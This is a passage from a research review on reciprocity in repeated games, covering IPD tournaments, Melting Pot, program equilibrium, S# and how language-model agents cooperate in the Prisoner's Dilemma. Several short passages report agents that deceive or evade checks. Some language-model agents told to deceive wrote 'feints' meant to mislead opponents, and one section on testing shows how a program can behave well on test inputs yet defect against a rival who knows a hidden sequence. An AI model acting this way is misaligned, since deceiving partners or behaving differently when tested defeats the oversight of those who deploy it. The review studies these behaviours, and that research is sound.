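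Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, varied the conditions much more widely. They ran 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies in the same library. Matches varied in length, noise and whether they had a fixed end or could stop after any round. No strategy did well in every type of tournament. DBS had the best typical rank in tournaments with modest noise but was not among the top 15 when matches ended at random. The lookup table came third in standard tournaments, fifth with random endings and outside the top 15 in both kinds of noisy tournament.

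The finite-state machine that had trained with noise came closest to being an exception, placing second or fourth in all four kinds of tournament. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that strategies made for noise generalise better, whether a person or an algorithm made them. The researchers also found that winners tended to be more forgiving in noisy games and quicker to retaliate in short ones, and that in most settings winners cooperated about as often as the average entrant.

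The opponents in these tournaments are random selections from the same library, so only the mix is new. This makes the tournaments a good test of how agents handle new conditions, but a weaker test of how they handle new partners.

### A learned rule with new payoffs and partners

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained Q-learners that remember two rounds. One of the learned strategies, which they call memory-two bilateral reciprocity (MTBR), was simple enough to state as a rule. It copies the partner's last move, with two exceptions. If MTBR cooperated in the first round and the partner defected, it cooperates again in the second. If both players have defected for two rounds in a row, it cooperates once.

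The training population consisted of 49 learners and 49 "mentors", which followed seven hand-designed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The reward combined the agent's own payoff with a bonus for scoring at least as much as its partner. Su and colleagues also set an unusually low payoff for mutual defection, 0.1 compared with 2 for mutual cooperation, to encourage cooperation. Even so, MTBR did not appear in every run, and it appeared more often when the learners met mentors more often.

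Against a permanent defector, MTBR soon settles into cooperating every third round. Over ten rounds its partner contrast is six in ten, whether it opens by cooperating or by defecting. This happens to match amTFT in the earlier worked example, although MTBR has no built-in punishment of fixed length. With the payoffs of Harper and colleagues' tournament, which Su and colleagues also used for testing, a permanent defector averages about 2.3 per round against MTBR in a long game, while a steady cooperator gets 3. Su and colleagues also prove that, for a wide range of payoffs, no strategy can average more against MTBR than the reward for mutual cooperation. Such a proof can replace testing against a trained exploiter, whose training might fail, but it is feasible only because MTBR's rule is so short.

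MTBR first played its seven mentors and came second to Gradual tit-for-tat, a hand-designed strategy that punishes for longer after each new defection. Su and colleagues then added eight strategies that had not been in training, several of them extortionate, and MTBR still earned more than nearly all the others. They also tested it in simulations among newer strategies from the literature and more than 10,000 random memory-one strategies.

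Much of the evidence for MTBR comes from evolving populations, in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. MTBR displaced Gradual tit-for-tat in these populations and usually took over entirely. The two strategies earn the same against each other, but MTBR won because it does better against itself. As a strategy spreads, it plays more of its games against copies of itself, so success in an evolving population partly reflects self-play. Payoffs against individual strangers are better evidence of how MTBR treats them.

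In games of 1,000 rounds instead of 20, MTBR took over in about 90 per cent of runs and generous tit-for-tat in the rest. When 5 per cent of moves were flipped, the two shared the population. MTBR did worst in some versions of the Snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better response to a defector.

Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Two players who take turns defecting then average 3.5 each, more than they would get from steady cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players that start with opposite moves fall into this pattern. Two MTBR players return to mutual cooperation after one round and get only 3 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this quick return to cooperation is MTBR's main advantage, but MTBR tracks moves and not payoffs, so it doesn't adjust when the payoffs change. amTFT would have to retrain its policies for the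 new game, but its rule for punishing could stay the same because it is based on the value of actions.

### Melting Pot

An IPD tournament needs only a list of strategies, but in games with movement, researchers must first build the unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a collection of such games with ready-made unfamiliar partners. It began with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and added support for games in which players have different roles.

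Researchers may train agents in a game for as long as they like, but not with the players who appear in the test scenarios. The agents under test are called the focal population, and the unfamiliar players are called the background population. Neither population learns during the test, and the main score is the focal population's average reward per player.

If five of eight players are focal, the scenario is in resident mode, which tests whether a group's way of cooperating still works when a few strangers join. If only one of the eight is focal, the scenario is in visitor mode, and that player has to work out how the others behave and respond accordingly. In a further mode, every player is a copy of the same focal agent. Leibo and colleagues use this mode to find agents that do well only when others take on complementary roles.

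Some of the background players are themselves reciprocators, such as one in Cleanup that cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. Leibo and colleagues built players like this by training bots to carry out simple behaviours, then joining the behaviours with short scripts of the form "if this happens, do that". Much like amTFT, these players combine learned skills with a hand-written response rule.

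Leibo and colleagues roughly classify about half of the original games as offering some scope for reciprocity. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players walk around collecting tokens for cooperation and defection. When two players interact, their tokens determine what they play, so one cooperation token and three defection tokens amount to cooperating with probability 0.25. Players can't see what others are carrying, so a reciprocator has to watch what they pick up or remember earlier meetings. The first version had eight players, and Agapiou and colleagues added a repeated version for two, which suits direct reciprocity better.

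Leibo and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms, none of which had a mechanism for reciprocity. They trained each in a selfish form and in a prosocial form that shared rewards among all the players. In Stag Hunt and a game of choosing between two conventions, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in self-play as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them. The selfish agents did better across the whole suite, but in Cleanup only the prosocial ones did significantly better than random play. Leibo and colleagues infer that agents will need to be selfish or prosocial depending on the circumstances.

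This is good evidence against both unconditional policies, and it makes reciprocity look like the obvious thing to try, but it doesn't show that a reciprocator would do well. A high Melting Pot score isn't a sign of reciprocity either, because it leaves out what the background players earn. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, an agent that always defects will outscore one that reciprocates. The background players' rewards, which Leibo and colleagues also measured, are as important as the main score for judging reciprocity. These rewards were usually higher when the background players were with prosocial agents.

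They estimated how high a score was possible by training agents directly in each test scenario for up to a billion steps. They call these agents exploiters too, but these train against the background players instead of the agent under test. In Cleanup and one version of Harvest, the exploiters did worse than some of the ordinary agents because they were selfish in games that called for cooperation.

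*Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses the entries to a contest that used Melting Pot. An entry that scored above 1 beat the best of the standard algorithms, and one that scored below 0 did worse than all of them. The paper also compares each entry's results with the abilities that different scenarios demand, to build a profile of its cooperative abilities. Such a profile could distinguish an agent that cooperates only with cooperators from one that earned its points in other ways. The 2024 Concordia contest, the subject of *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), applied a similar test to agents built on language models.

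### Coins without memory

A test with a held-out partner can reveal reciprocity only if the agent's response depends on how that partner has behaved. In Coins, it can be hard to tell whether the response does. Khan and colleagues found that the Good Shepherd, which has no memory and so should be unable to retaliate, did about as well in Coins as Shaper. Against naive learners, the Good Shepherd earned 5.4 per episode and Shaper earned 4.6, a difference within the variation between runs, and both gained at the learners' expense.

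Khan and colleagues attribute this to how coins reappear. In their version, as soon as a player takes a coin, a new one of the same colour appears on a random square. If both players reach a coin together, both collect it, and it is the wrong colour for one of them. If the replacement lands on the same square, both players and a coin are in one place. This almost never happens any other way, so an agent that sees it can infer, without any memory, that somebody has just defected.

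This particular coincidence is uncommon, but it illustrates a general problem, which is that an agent can seem to respond to its partner while ignoring it. An agent that always takes the nearest coin will take mostly its own colour when its partner collects only the partner's colour, because the partner's coins disappear quickly. If the partner takes everything, the two colours are equally available, and half of the agent's coins are the wrong colour. A partner contrast based on wrong-coloured coins would therefore be positive, and the agent would seem to be punishing the partner that took its coins.

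A fairer test would bring two games to the same arrangement of players and coins, one after a series of thefts by the partner and the other after none. An agent without memory would choose each action with the same probability in both games. If a recurrent agent steals more often after the thefts, its behaviour depends on the partner's past. Experimenters have to find out what a learned agent is responding to, whereas designers of amTFT agents already know that the rule uses a running debit.

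Khan and colleagues found another way that results in Coins can mislead. A well-trained agent can pick up nearly every coin before an inexperienced partner reaches it, so the partner hardly learns to play. The partner then takes few coins of the other agent's colour, even though it hasn't learned to cooperate. The researchers suggest first checking that a new partner can learn alongside a trained naive learner.

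Memory made a clear difference in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Against a naive learner, Shaper averaged 0.9 per round, close to the maximum of 1, while the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, averaged 0. A game in which memoryless agents fail is better for studying learned reciprocity than Coins, although the players in Matching Pennies can't both gain by cooperating.

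### Putting both kinds in one game

Methods have been compared only piecemeal in games with movement. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT against policies of their own, and Eccles and colleagues compared their imitators with amTFT only informally. Lee and colleagues ran tournaments between the Reciprocator and other methods that learn during play. The Bayesian Reciprocator was tested on new games but not against trained networks. We can't tell from these results whether a hand-written rule copes better with unfamiliar partners than a learned one.

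A direct comparison would use a single game in which the current state does not reveal what happened earlier, such as the two-player token game from Melting Pot. It would include amTFT, a niceness-matching imitator, a RUSP agent and an agent trained with a mixed pool of partners, each from several training runs. All of them would stop learning before the test, then play agents from other runs and other methods, as well as held-out partners that always cooperate, always defect, defect briefly and then return to cooperation, or cooperate clumsily. Each would also face a new exploiter with the same amount of training. The experimenter would record both players' rewards throughout and repeat the tests with different payoffs and game lengths.

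The hardest decision would be how much information to give each agent. amTFT needs a simulator and its partner's reward function during play, whereas a RUSP agent needs special information only in training, and Melting Pot's rules limit agents at test time to their own view of the game. If amTFT won with its simulator, the simulator might explain the win, so the experiment would need a second version of amTFT that relies on a learned estimate of the partner's gains. That estimate would be hard to get right with unfamiliar partners, because they are likely to take actions that cooperative players never take.

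## Can an observer tell which reciprocal rule an agent follows?

Tests with unfamiliar partners show how an agent responded to the moves those partners made. A partner or an owner may also need to know how the agent would respond to untried moves. A reciprocal rule is legible if a partner can work it out from play, and verifiable if someone can establish that the agent will keep to it.

Legibility matters because a partner responds only to incentives it can detect. If retaliation comes too late or too irregularly for the partner to connect it with its own defection, it lowers both players' rewards without deterring future defection. Verifiability matters most to whoever deploys the agent, who wants to know when it will retaliate and for how long. For example, a shop owner might refuse to use a pricing program that could respond to a rival's one-day sale with a month of price cuts.

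An agent can be easy to predict without any proof of the rule it follows, or the reverse. After a neural network has copied its partner's last move for 50 rounds, the partner can predict it well, but nobody has established what the network would do after a pattern of moves it has not met. Conversely, a designer might prove that a program punishes every defection after a delay set by a secret random number, but a partner would struggle to learn that rule from play.

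### How long a partner needs

Eccles and colleagues suggested that amTFT did better than their imitators in Coins because its reciprocity was "precise and extreme". Imprecise reciprocity can be hard to detect in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD). Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates and 0.2 after its partner defects. Its degree of reciprocity is the difference, 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so in a long game the partner earns more by cooperating. But a partner that estimates the two probabilities by counting needs about 130 rounds after each kind of move before an estimate of 0.6 lies two standard errors above the threshold. Tit-for-tat responds to each move the same way every time, so a few rounds provide strong evidence.

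People respond to a tit-for-tat partner, although it is less clear that they recognise the rule. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, the odds that a participant cooperated were 2.53 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with one that moved at random, and the gap widened over the rounds. With a partner that always cooperated, the odds were 2.34 times as high as with the random one. Many participants may have been responding just to a cooperative partner, because anyone who cooperated throughout would have seen the same moves from the tit-for-tat partner as from the one that always cooperated.

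### Cooperation hides the rule

An observer has the same difficulty telling strategies apart. Of the six memory-one strategies in the first section, all but unconditional defection cooperate in every round with a partner that always cooperates. Against that partner, only two of the five probabilities that define each of these cooperating strategies affect its play, the one for the opening move and the one for the round after mutual cooperation, and both are the same in all five strategies.

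The hidden probabilities may be the reason the partner cooperates. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that two players can earn the full rewards of cooperation with policies that threaten to defect in situations that never arise. Two grim-trigger players do this. A more effective threat leaves less evidence in their games because the players carry it out less often.

To identify the rule, an observer therefore has to provoke the agent or simulate a provocation. In the following test, the partner defects in rounds 2 and 4 whatever the agent does (C stands for cooperate and D for defect).

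| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test partner | C | D | C | D | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | C or D | C | C or D |

A five-round test can distinguish the four deterministic strategies. Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with probability ½, so it has a one in four chance of behaving exactly like unconditional cooperation during the test, and the same chance of behaving exactly like tit-for-tat. The chance that it forgives every defection falls to about 3 per cent after five defections. Estimating its forgiveness rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 defections.

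An agent that provokes a real partner also loses points. In the first section's example, a single defection lost 1.6 points against tit-for-tat and 16 against grim trigger. An agent's owner can avoid this loss by testing a copy, but a partner from another company usually can't.

### How much testing is enough?

The five-round test works only if the observer already knows that the agent follows one of the listed rules. A recurrent network can use the whole history of play, so it may respond differently to each of the 1,048,576 possible ten-round histories (4¹⁰, with four possible outcomes per round).

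Exhaustive testing can require fewer histories than this. If the agent never acts at random, the partner's moves determine the agent's moves, so only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ten-round histories can occur, and a computer could play them all in moments. But the number doubles with each further round and exceeds 10³⁰ at 100 rounds. If moves sometimes go wrong by accident, the other histories can also occur.

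In longer games, experimenters have to sample. Suppose an agent behaves as expected in 300 independent test games. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The experimenter can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 games without a failure.

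This bound covers only situations drawn in the same way as the test games. An agent might play tit-for-tat except after one particular sequence of ten moves by its partner, when it defects for good. A test partner that chooses its moves by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that sequence in its first ten moves. If each game tests only those ten moves and the response to them, there is about a 75 per cent chance that the exception never appears in 300 games. The agent's failure rate is below 1 per cent against such partners, but 100 per cent against a rival that has discovered the sequence and plays it.

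*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about players who submit programs to act for them, where each program receives some information about the other. If both players can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, and neither randomises its choice of program, the stable outcomes are just those of the original game. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program from the outside allows such substitutions, because the program can behave differently on any untested input. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter opportunism only if the program's real inputs are indistinguishable from test inputs.

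### What a hand-written rule leaves unread

Reading an agent's rule would avoid the sampling problem, and amTFT's rule is readable. A reader who knows the debit (the running total of the partner's gains from deviating), the threshold and the length of punishment can tell exactly which policy amTFT will use next.

The debit is harder to predict because every estimate behind it depends on neural networks, so a reader can't tell from the rule alone whether a particular detour in Coins will count as a defection. The selfish policy is also a network, so even someone who knows how long a punishment will last may not know what the agent will do during it.

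Simulation also adds random error to the estimated gain. If the partner's total reward has a standard deviation of 5 points across simulated games, and amTFT runs 100 games for each of the two actions it compares, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.7. A harmless detour could then add half a point to the debit by chance.

Even the readable part needs checking. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's printed algorithm, one line calculates the length of punishment from the debit, but the next sets it using the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the second line would not require the partner to lose anything. Their explanation in the text uses the debit, so this is presumably a slip. A reader can find the error because the rule is written down, whereas an equivalent fault in a network's weights would show up only in behaviour.

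### Extracting a simpler policy

Researchers can also train a simple program to imitate a network and then inspect the program. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method for doing this. VIPER produces a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the current situation. It runs the tree, records the situations that arise and computes the action the network would have taken in each. It then fits a new tree to all the data collected so far, giving more weight to situations where a bad action would lose a lot of reward, and repeats the process.

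The trees are simple enough for automated solvers to check. Bastani and colleagues used solvers to check, for example, whether a controller for a simplified game of Pong could ever miss the ball. This check covers every starting position in the model of the game, which test games can't do, however many are run.

Applying VIPER to a reciprocator would raise two difficulties. First, the tree needs the relevant history as input, so someone must choose features such as the partner's last move or its number of defections. Second, if the games used to train the tree are between two cooperators, a tree that always outputs "cooperate" will match the network perfectly. Identifying the reciprocal rule therefore requires including partners that defect.

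Later work addresses parts of this. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted the memory of a recurrent network into a limited number of states, producing a diagram of what the agent remembers and what changes that memory. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to several agents, whose trees have to work well together. Neither paper is about reciprocity. The nearest example among reciprocal agents is MTBR. Su and colleagues could state it as a short rule and analyse it mathematically, but it came from learners with only two rounds of memory.

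A proof about a tree extracted from a network applies only to the tree. If the designer deploys the tree in place of the network, the proof is only as useful as the model of the game it relies on. If the network stays in use, the designer has to show that the two agree, and even if they agree in 300 tests out of 300, they could again still disagree in about 1 per cent of cases. A tree that follows a complicated network closely may also be too large for a person to read, even if a solver can still check it.

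### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike the methods so far, in which a person inspects the agent, a program game lets the agents inspect each other. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code before choosing a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a pair of programs that neither player can profitably replace.

His simplest example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most the payoff for mutual defection. The rule is fragile because the program defects even against a copy of itself with one extra space in the code.

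DupocBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced in 2022, bases its choice on how its opponent will behave rather than on the exact text of the opponent's code. It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot can never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

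Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is generous enough. This result is less obvious, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. If a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the proven statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional claim itself. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that proving "if this statement has a proof, it is true" is enough to prove the statement. A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, and both programs find it.

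DupocBot cooperates if it can prove, within a length limit, that its partner will cooperate, so it needs no history of play. Its rule is verifiable in an unusually strong sense, but a partner that can't follow the proof can learn little from it. DupocBot may also defect against a program that would have cooperated, because the proof is too long for its limit. Duclaux and colleagues used a computer proof checker to work out how pairs of programs from a library of eight would play, and the results of two pairings involving DupocBot depended on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

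They also gave programs partial information about their opponents. A setting called caution determined how sure a program had to be that it was facing a suitable partner before it cooperated. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight toy programs, but the experiment illustrates that agents may need to see only part of each other's code to cooperate.

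Deep reinforcement learning agents fit this scheme badly. Their source code is mostly a list of weights, and publishing the weights does not make the policy readable. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing even ordinary code proved so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs. That paper instead has players write their strategies in prose for a language model to interpret. This makes the strategies easier to read, but each player then depends on the model's interpretation.

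Language models can also write and read the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested models on 239 IPD strategies written by people. From the code alone, a model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

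Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner take this as encouraging evidence that an agent could recognise a conditional cooperator from its code. But the test partner never defects, so the correct answer is the same for tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. The benchmark measures whether a model can trace a program, which is necessary but not sufficient for recognising reciprocity. The same 239 programs would be a much better test with an added partner that defects once.

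In a second experiment, a language model (Kimi K2) wrote programs to play ten rounds of the IPD or Coins. It then saw the opponent's program and rewrote its own, for ten versions in all. The programs could read each other's code during play. They did this most in the first version and much less later, apparently because the model had begun adapting its program between versions. In the IPD, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. A transparent rule was easy to write in that game and needed no access to the other program's code.

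Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also told some of the agents to use deception where it helped. Only these agents often wrote feints, programs that another language model judged to be designed mainly to mislead the opponent. Access to source code therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand it. Formal verification could help, but none of these experiments used it.

### Announcing one's intentions

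People often make their rules clear by stating them. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) built this ability into an agent called S#. S# extends an earlier algorithm, S++, which chooses among a set of ready-made strategies and considers switching when its payoffs fall below the level it has come to expect. The paper compared 25 algorithms, and only S++ ranked near the top on all six measures at every game length.

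Several of its strategies offer the partner a division of the payoffs and punish any departure until the partner is worse off than if it had complied. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 to a lone defector, a partner that defects once gains 2. One round of mutual defection only cancels that gain, so the punishment lasts a second round.

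People did not reliably respond to this. In an initial study of four games, S++ and its human partners cooperated with each other in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. S# uses the same strategies but also sends messages tied to them. It begins by proposing an outcome and threatening to punish any deviation. It praises a partner that complies. If a partner gains by deviating, S# warns that punishment will follow, then announces forgiveness when the punishment ends. It also considers the partner's proposals when choosing a strategy, but gives less weight to proposals from partners that break their own.

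Crandall and colleagues ran three user studies of S#, with 220 participants and 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game against each other and against S#. The interface hid whether a partner was human. In some conditions, players could send messages from a fixed list before each round. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Participants rated S#'s intentions about as clear as those of human partners.

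Pairs of S# agents cooperated more consistently than pairs of humans or pairs of one human and one S# agent. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the fact that S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually did what it had proposed, whereas many people abandoned cooperation and didn't follow through on their proposals. S#'s messages are informative because the same internal state produces both its messages and its moves. A language model's stated reasons for its moves are not guaranteed to reflect how it chose them.

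The experiment is good evidence that messages help, but it does not isolate the effect of revealing a rule, because it switched proposals and threats on or off together. A proposal helps two players settle on the same outcome, while with a threat, the agent tells its partner what will happen if the partner defects. An early version of the agent that sent messages but ignored replies also earned more with people in a game about sharing blocks, so sending messages can help even when the agent ignores the replies. Comparing proposals alone with proposals plus threats would be a more direct test of legibility.

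Announcements also don't verify which rule an agent follows. An agent can make them freely and isn't bound by them, so its partner has to check them against its play. If a threat deters every defection, the partner never sees whether the agent would carry it out. L-TFT's announcements of punishment have the same weakness. S# also relied on a fixed list of messages, and Crandall and colleagues' trials covered only two-player games with full information.

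Hiding the partner's identity may have mattered too. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or S++, without messages. They told half the participants the truth about what their partner was and misled the other half. Overall, participants cooperated 46 per cent of the time with S++ and 41 per cent with people. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated S++'s advantage. Telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot like a human made no difference.

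Participants in that study learned what their partner was but not what rule it followed, so an explanation of the rule might have helped. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people who knew they were dealing with a machine exchanged messages with it before each choice. They cooperated with language-model agents designed to act fairly about as often as with other people, but less with agents designed to be selfish or always cooperative. Each participant met a new partner every round, so the agents could not back their words with a threat to retaliate later.

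## Do language-model agents reciprocate, and what does reinforcement training change?

Language models can play the same repeated games as the agents in earlier sections, but they start with habits that those agents have to learn. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, much of it by or about people who return favours and hold grudges, and some of it about tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments. They then train it to be helpful. A model that reciprocates in its first Prisoner's Dilemma learned to do so from this training rather than from playing the game.

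### A game made of text

The program that runs the game sends the model a new prompt in every round. The prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is typical. It describes the payoffs in words, gives the total number of rounds (ten in most games), lists both players' past moves, and then presents a choice between two options with arbitrary labels, such as J and F. The model answers in text, and the program extracts the choice and adds both players' moves to the next prompt.

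The model's weights stay fixed during the game, so it can respond to its partner only through the history in the prompt. The small sequence models that Weis and colleagues trained also adapt to a partner without changing their weights. Researchers decide how much history to include. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) normally included five rounds, so a betrayal in round 1 was no longer in the prompt by round 7.

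### Reciprocity in recent models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on a set of games, ten of which were about cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The partners included fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and unconditional defection. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated just after their partner cooperated and just after it defected, across all the cooperation games. The last column is the degree of reciprocity from the first section, the difference between these two rates.

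| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Degree of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

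In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma that Affonso used, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. At the rates in the table, a partner that always cooperated with Claude Opus 4.6 would average about 2.8 points per round, and one that always defected would average about 1.2. With GPT-5 Mini, the figures would be 0.3 and 1.1. By this estimate, always cooperating scores higher than always defecting with the first five models but not with the last three. The estimate is rough because the rates mix the Prisoner's Dilemma with other games.

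Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate right after a defection. But tit-for-tat also never cooperates right after a defection. The two strategies differ in what they do after the partner resumes cooperating, and neither rate measures that situation separately. Affonso also applies the label inconsistently, calling GPT-4.1 a "strict reciprocator" even though it forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

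Affonso found that overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this gap may arise because the models faced different partners. Nine of the larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy. The other 16 also played one another. A reciprocal model cooperates less with uncooperative partners, so the overall rates of the two groups aren't directly comparable.

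A second study, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), supports the finding that recent models respond strongly to their partners. It tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and the partner's strategy accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in cooperation that the other factors left unexplained. The three models behaved fairly similarly, so the near-constant defection of GPT-5 Mini and Nano is probably not typical of OpenAI's larger models.

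A high rate of cooperation alone does not show reciprocity. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told open-source models that their opponent would change between rounds. Several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for people in comparable experiments. A player in this setting is unlikely to have a favour returned by the same partner, so these models seem to have a general habit of cooperating.

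### Earlier models and changing characters

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) was the first widely cited study of this kind. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest but had trouble coordinating when it and its partner preferred different outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it kept defecting against a partner that had defected once and then gone back to cooperating. This is better evidence of a grudge than Affonso's rates, because GPT-4 was no longer responding to ongoing defection.

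Fontana, Pierri and Aiello's *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against partners that defected at random at various rates. It also tested the models' comprehension of the rules and the record of play. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the partner defected less than 30 per cent of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated. Because a random partner's moves don't depend on the other player's, a purely selfish player would always defect. When these models cooperated with a mostly cooperative partner, they were reciprocating, even though defecting would have raised their own score.

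Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into seven evolutionary tournaments. The main ones began with 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models. All players played each other in each of five phases, and the strategies that scored best gained copies in the next phase. Depending on the condition, a match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. With the payoffs used, which Affonso also used, cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat when that chance is at most one third. Standard theory therefore favours cooperating with a tit-for-tat player in the 10 and 25 per cent conditions and defecting in the 75 per cent condition.

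The models survived almost every tournament, but they played differently. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even in tournaments where this badly hurt their results. Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to resume cooperating after being exploited. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints". But they ran each main condition only once, so the tournaments don't show how much the outcomes would vary by chance.

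Payne and Alloui-Cros found GPT-4o Mini more cooperative than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Affonso found the same, with GPT-4o Mini cooperating 50.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 per cent, but the order reversed in later models. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent. All four models belonged to the group that played one another, which makes this comparison sounder than the one between GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6. An owner who tests one version of a model can't assume that the next will treat partners in the same way.

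### Is the model playing the game or the prompt?

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear throughout the literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model may be repeating advice from its training data instead of working out how to play. Researchers often leave out the game's name and give the moves neutral labels, but the model can still recognize the game from the payoffs.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that an uncertain ending makes memorised answers less useful. But the literature also covers how the chance of another round changes the best strategy, and a model could have learned that principle too. Their prompts also didn't disguise the game, since models had to answer with a C or a D.

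A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf tried this with twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In one version of the game, cooperating always gave a higher payoff, so there was never a reason to defect. Qwen3-32B cooperated in rounds one to nine but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as if it were following a script for the ordinary game. Three of the ten models with usable results showed some final-round defection of this kind. Asking a model whether it recognised the game did not help predict how it would play.

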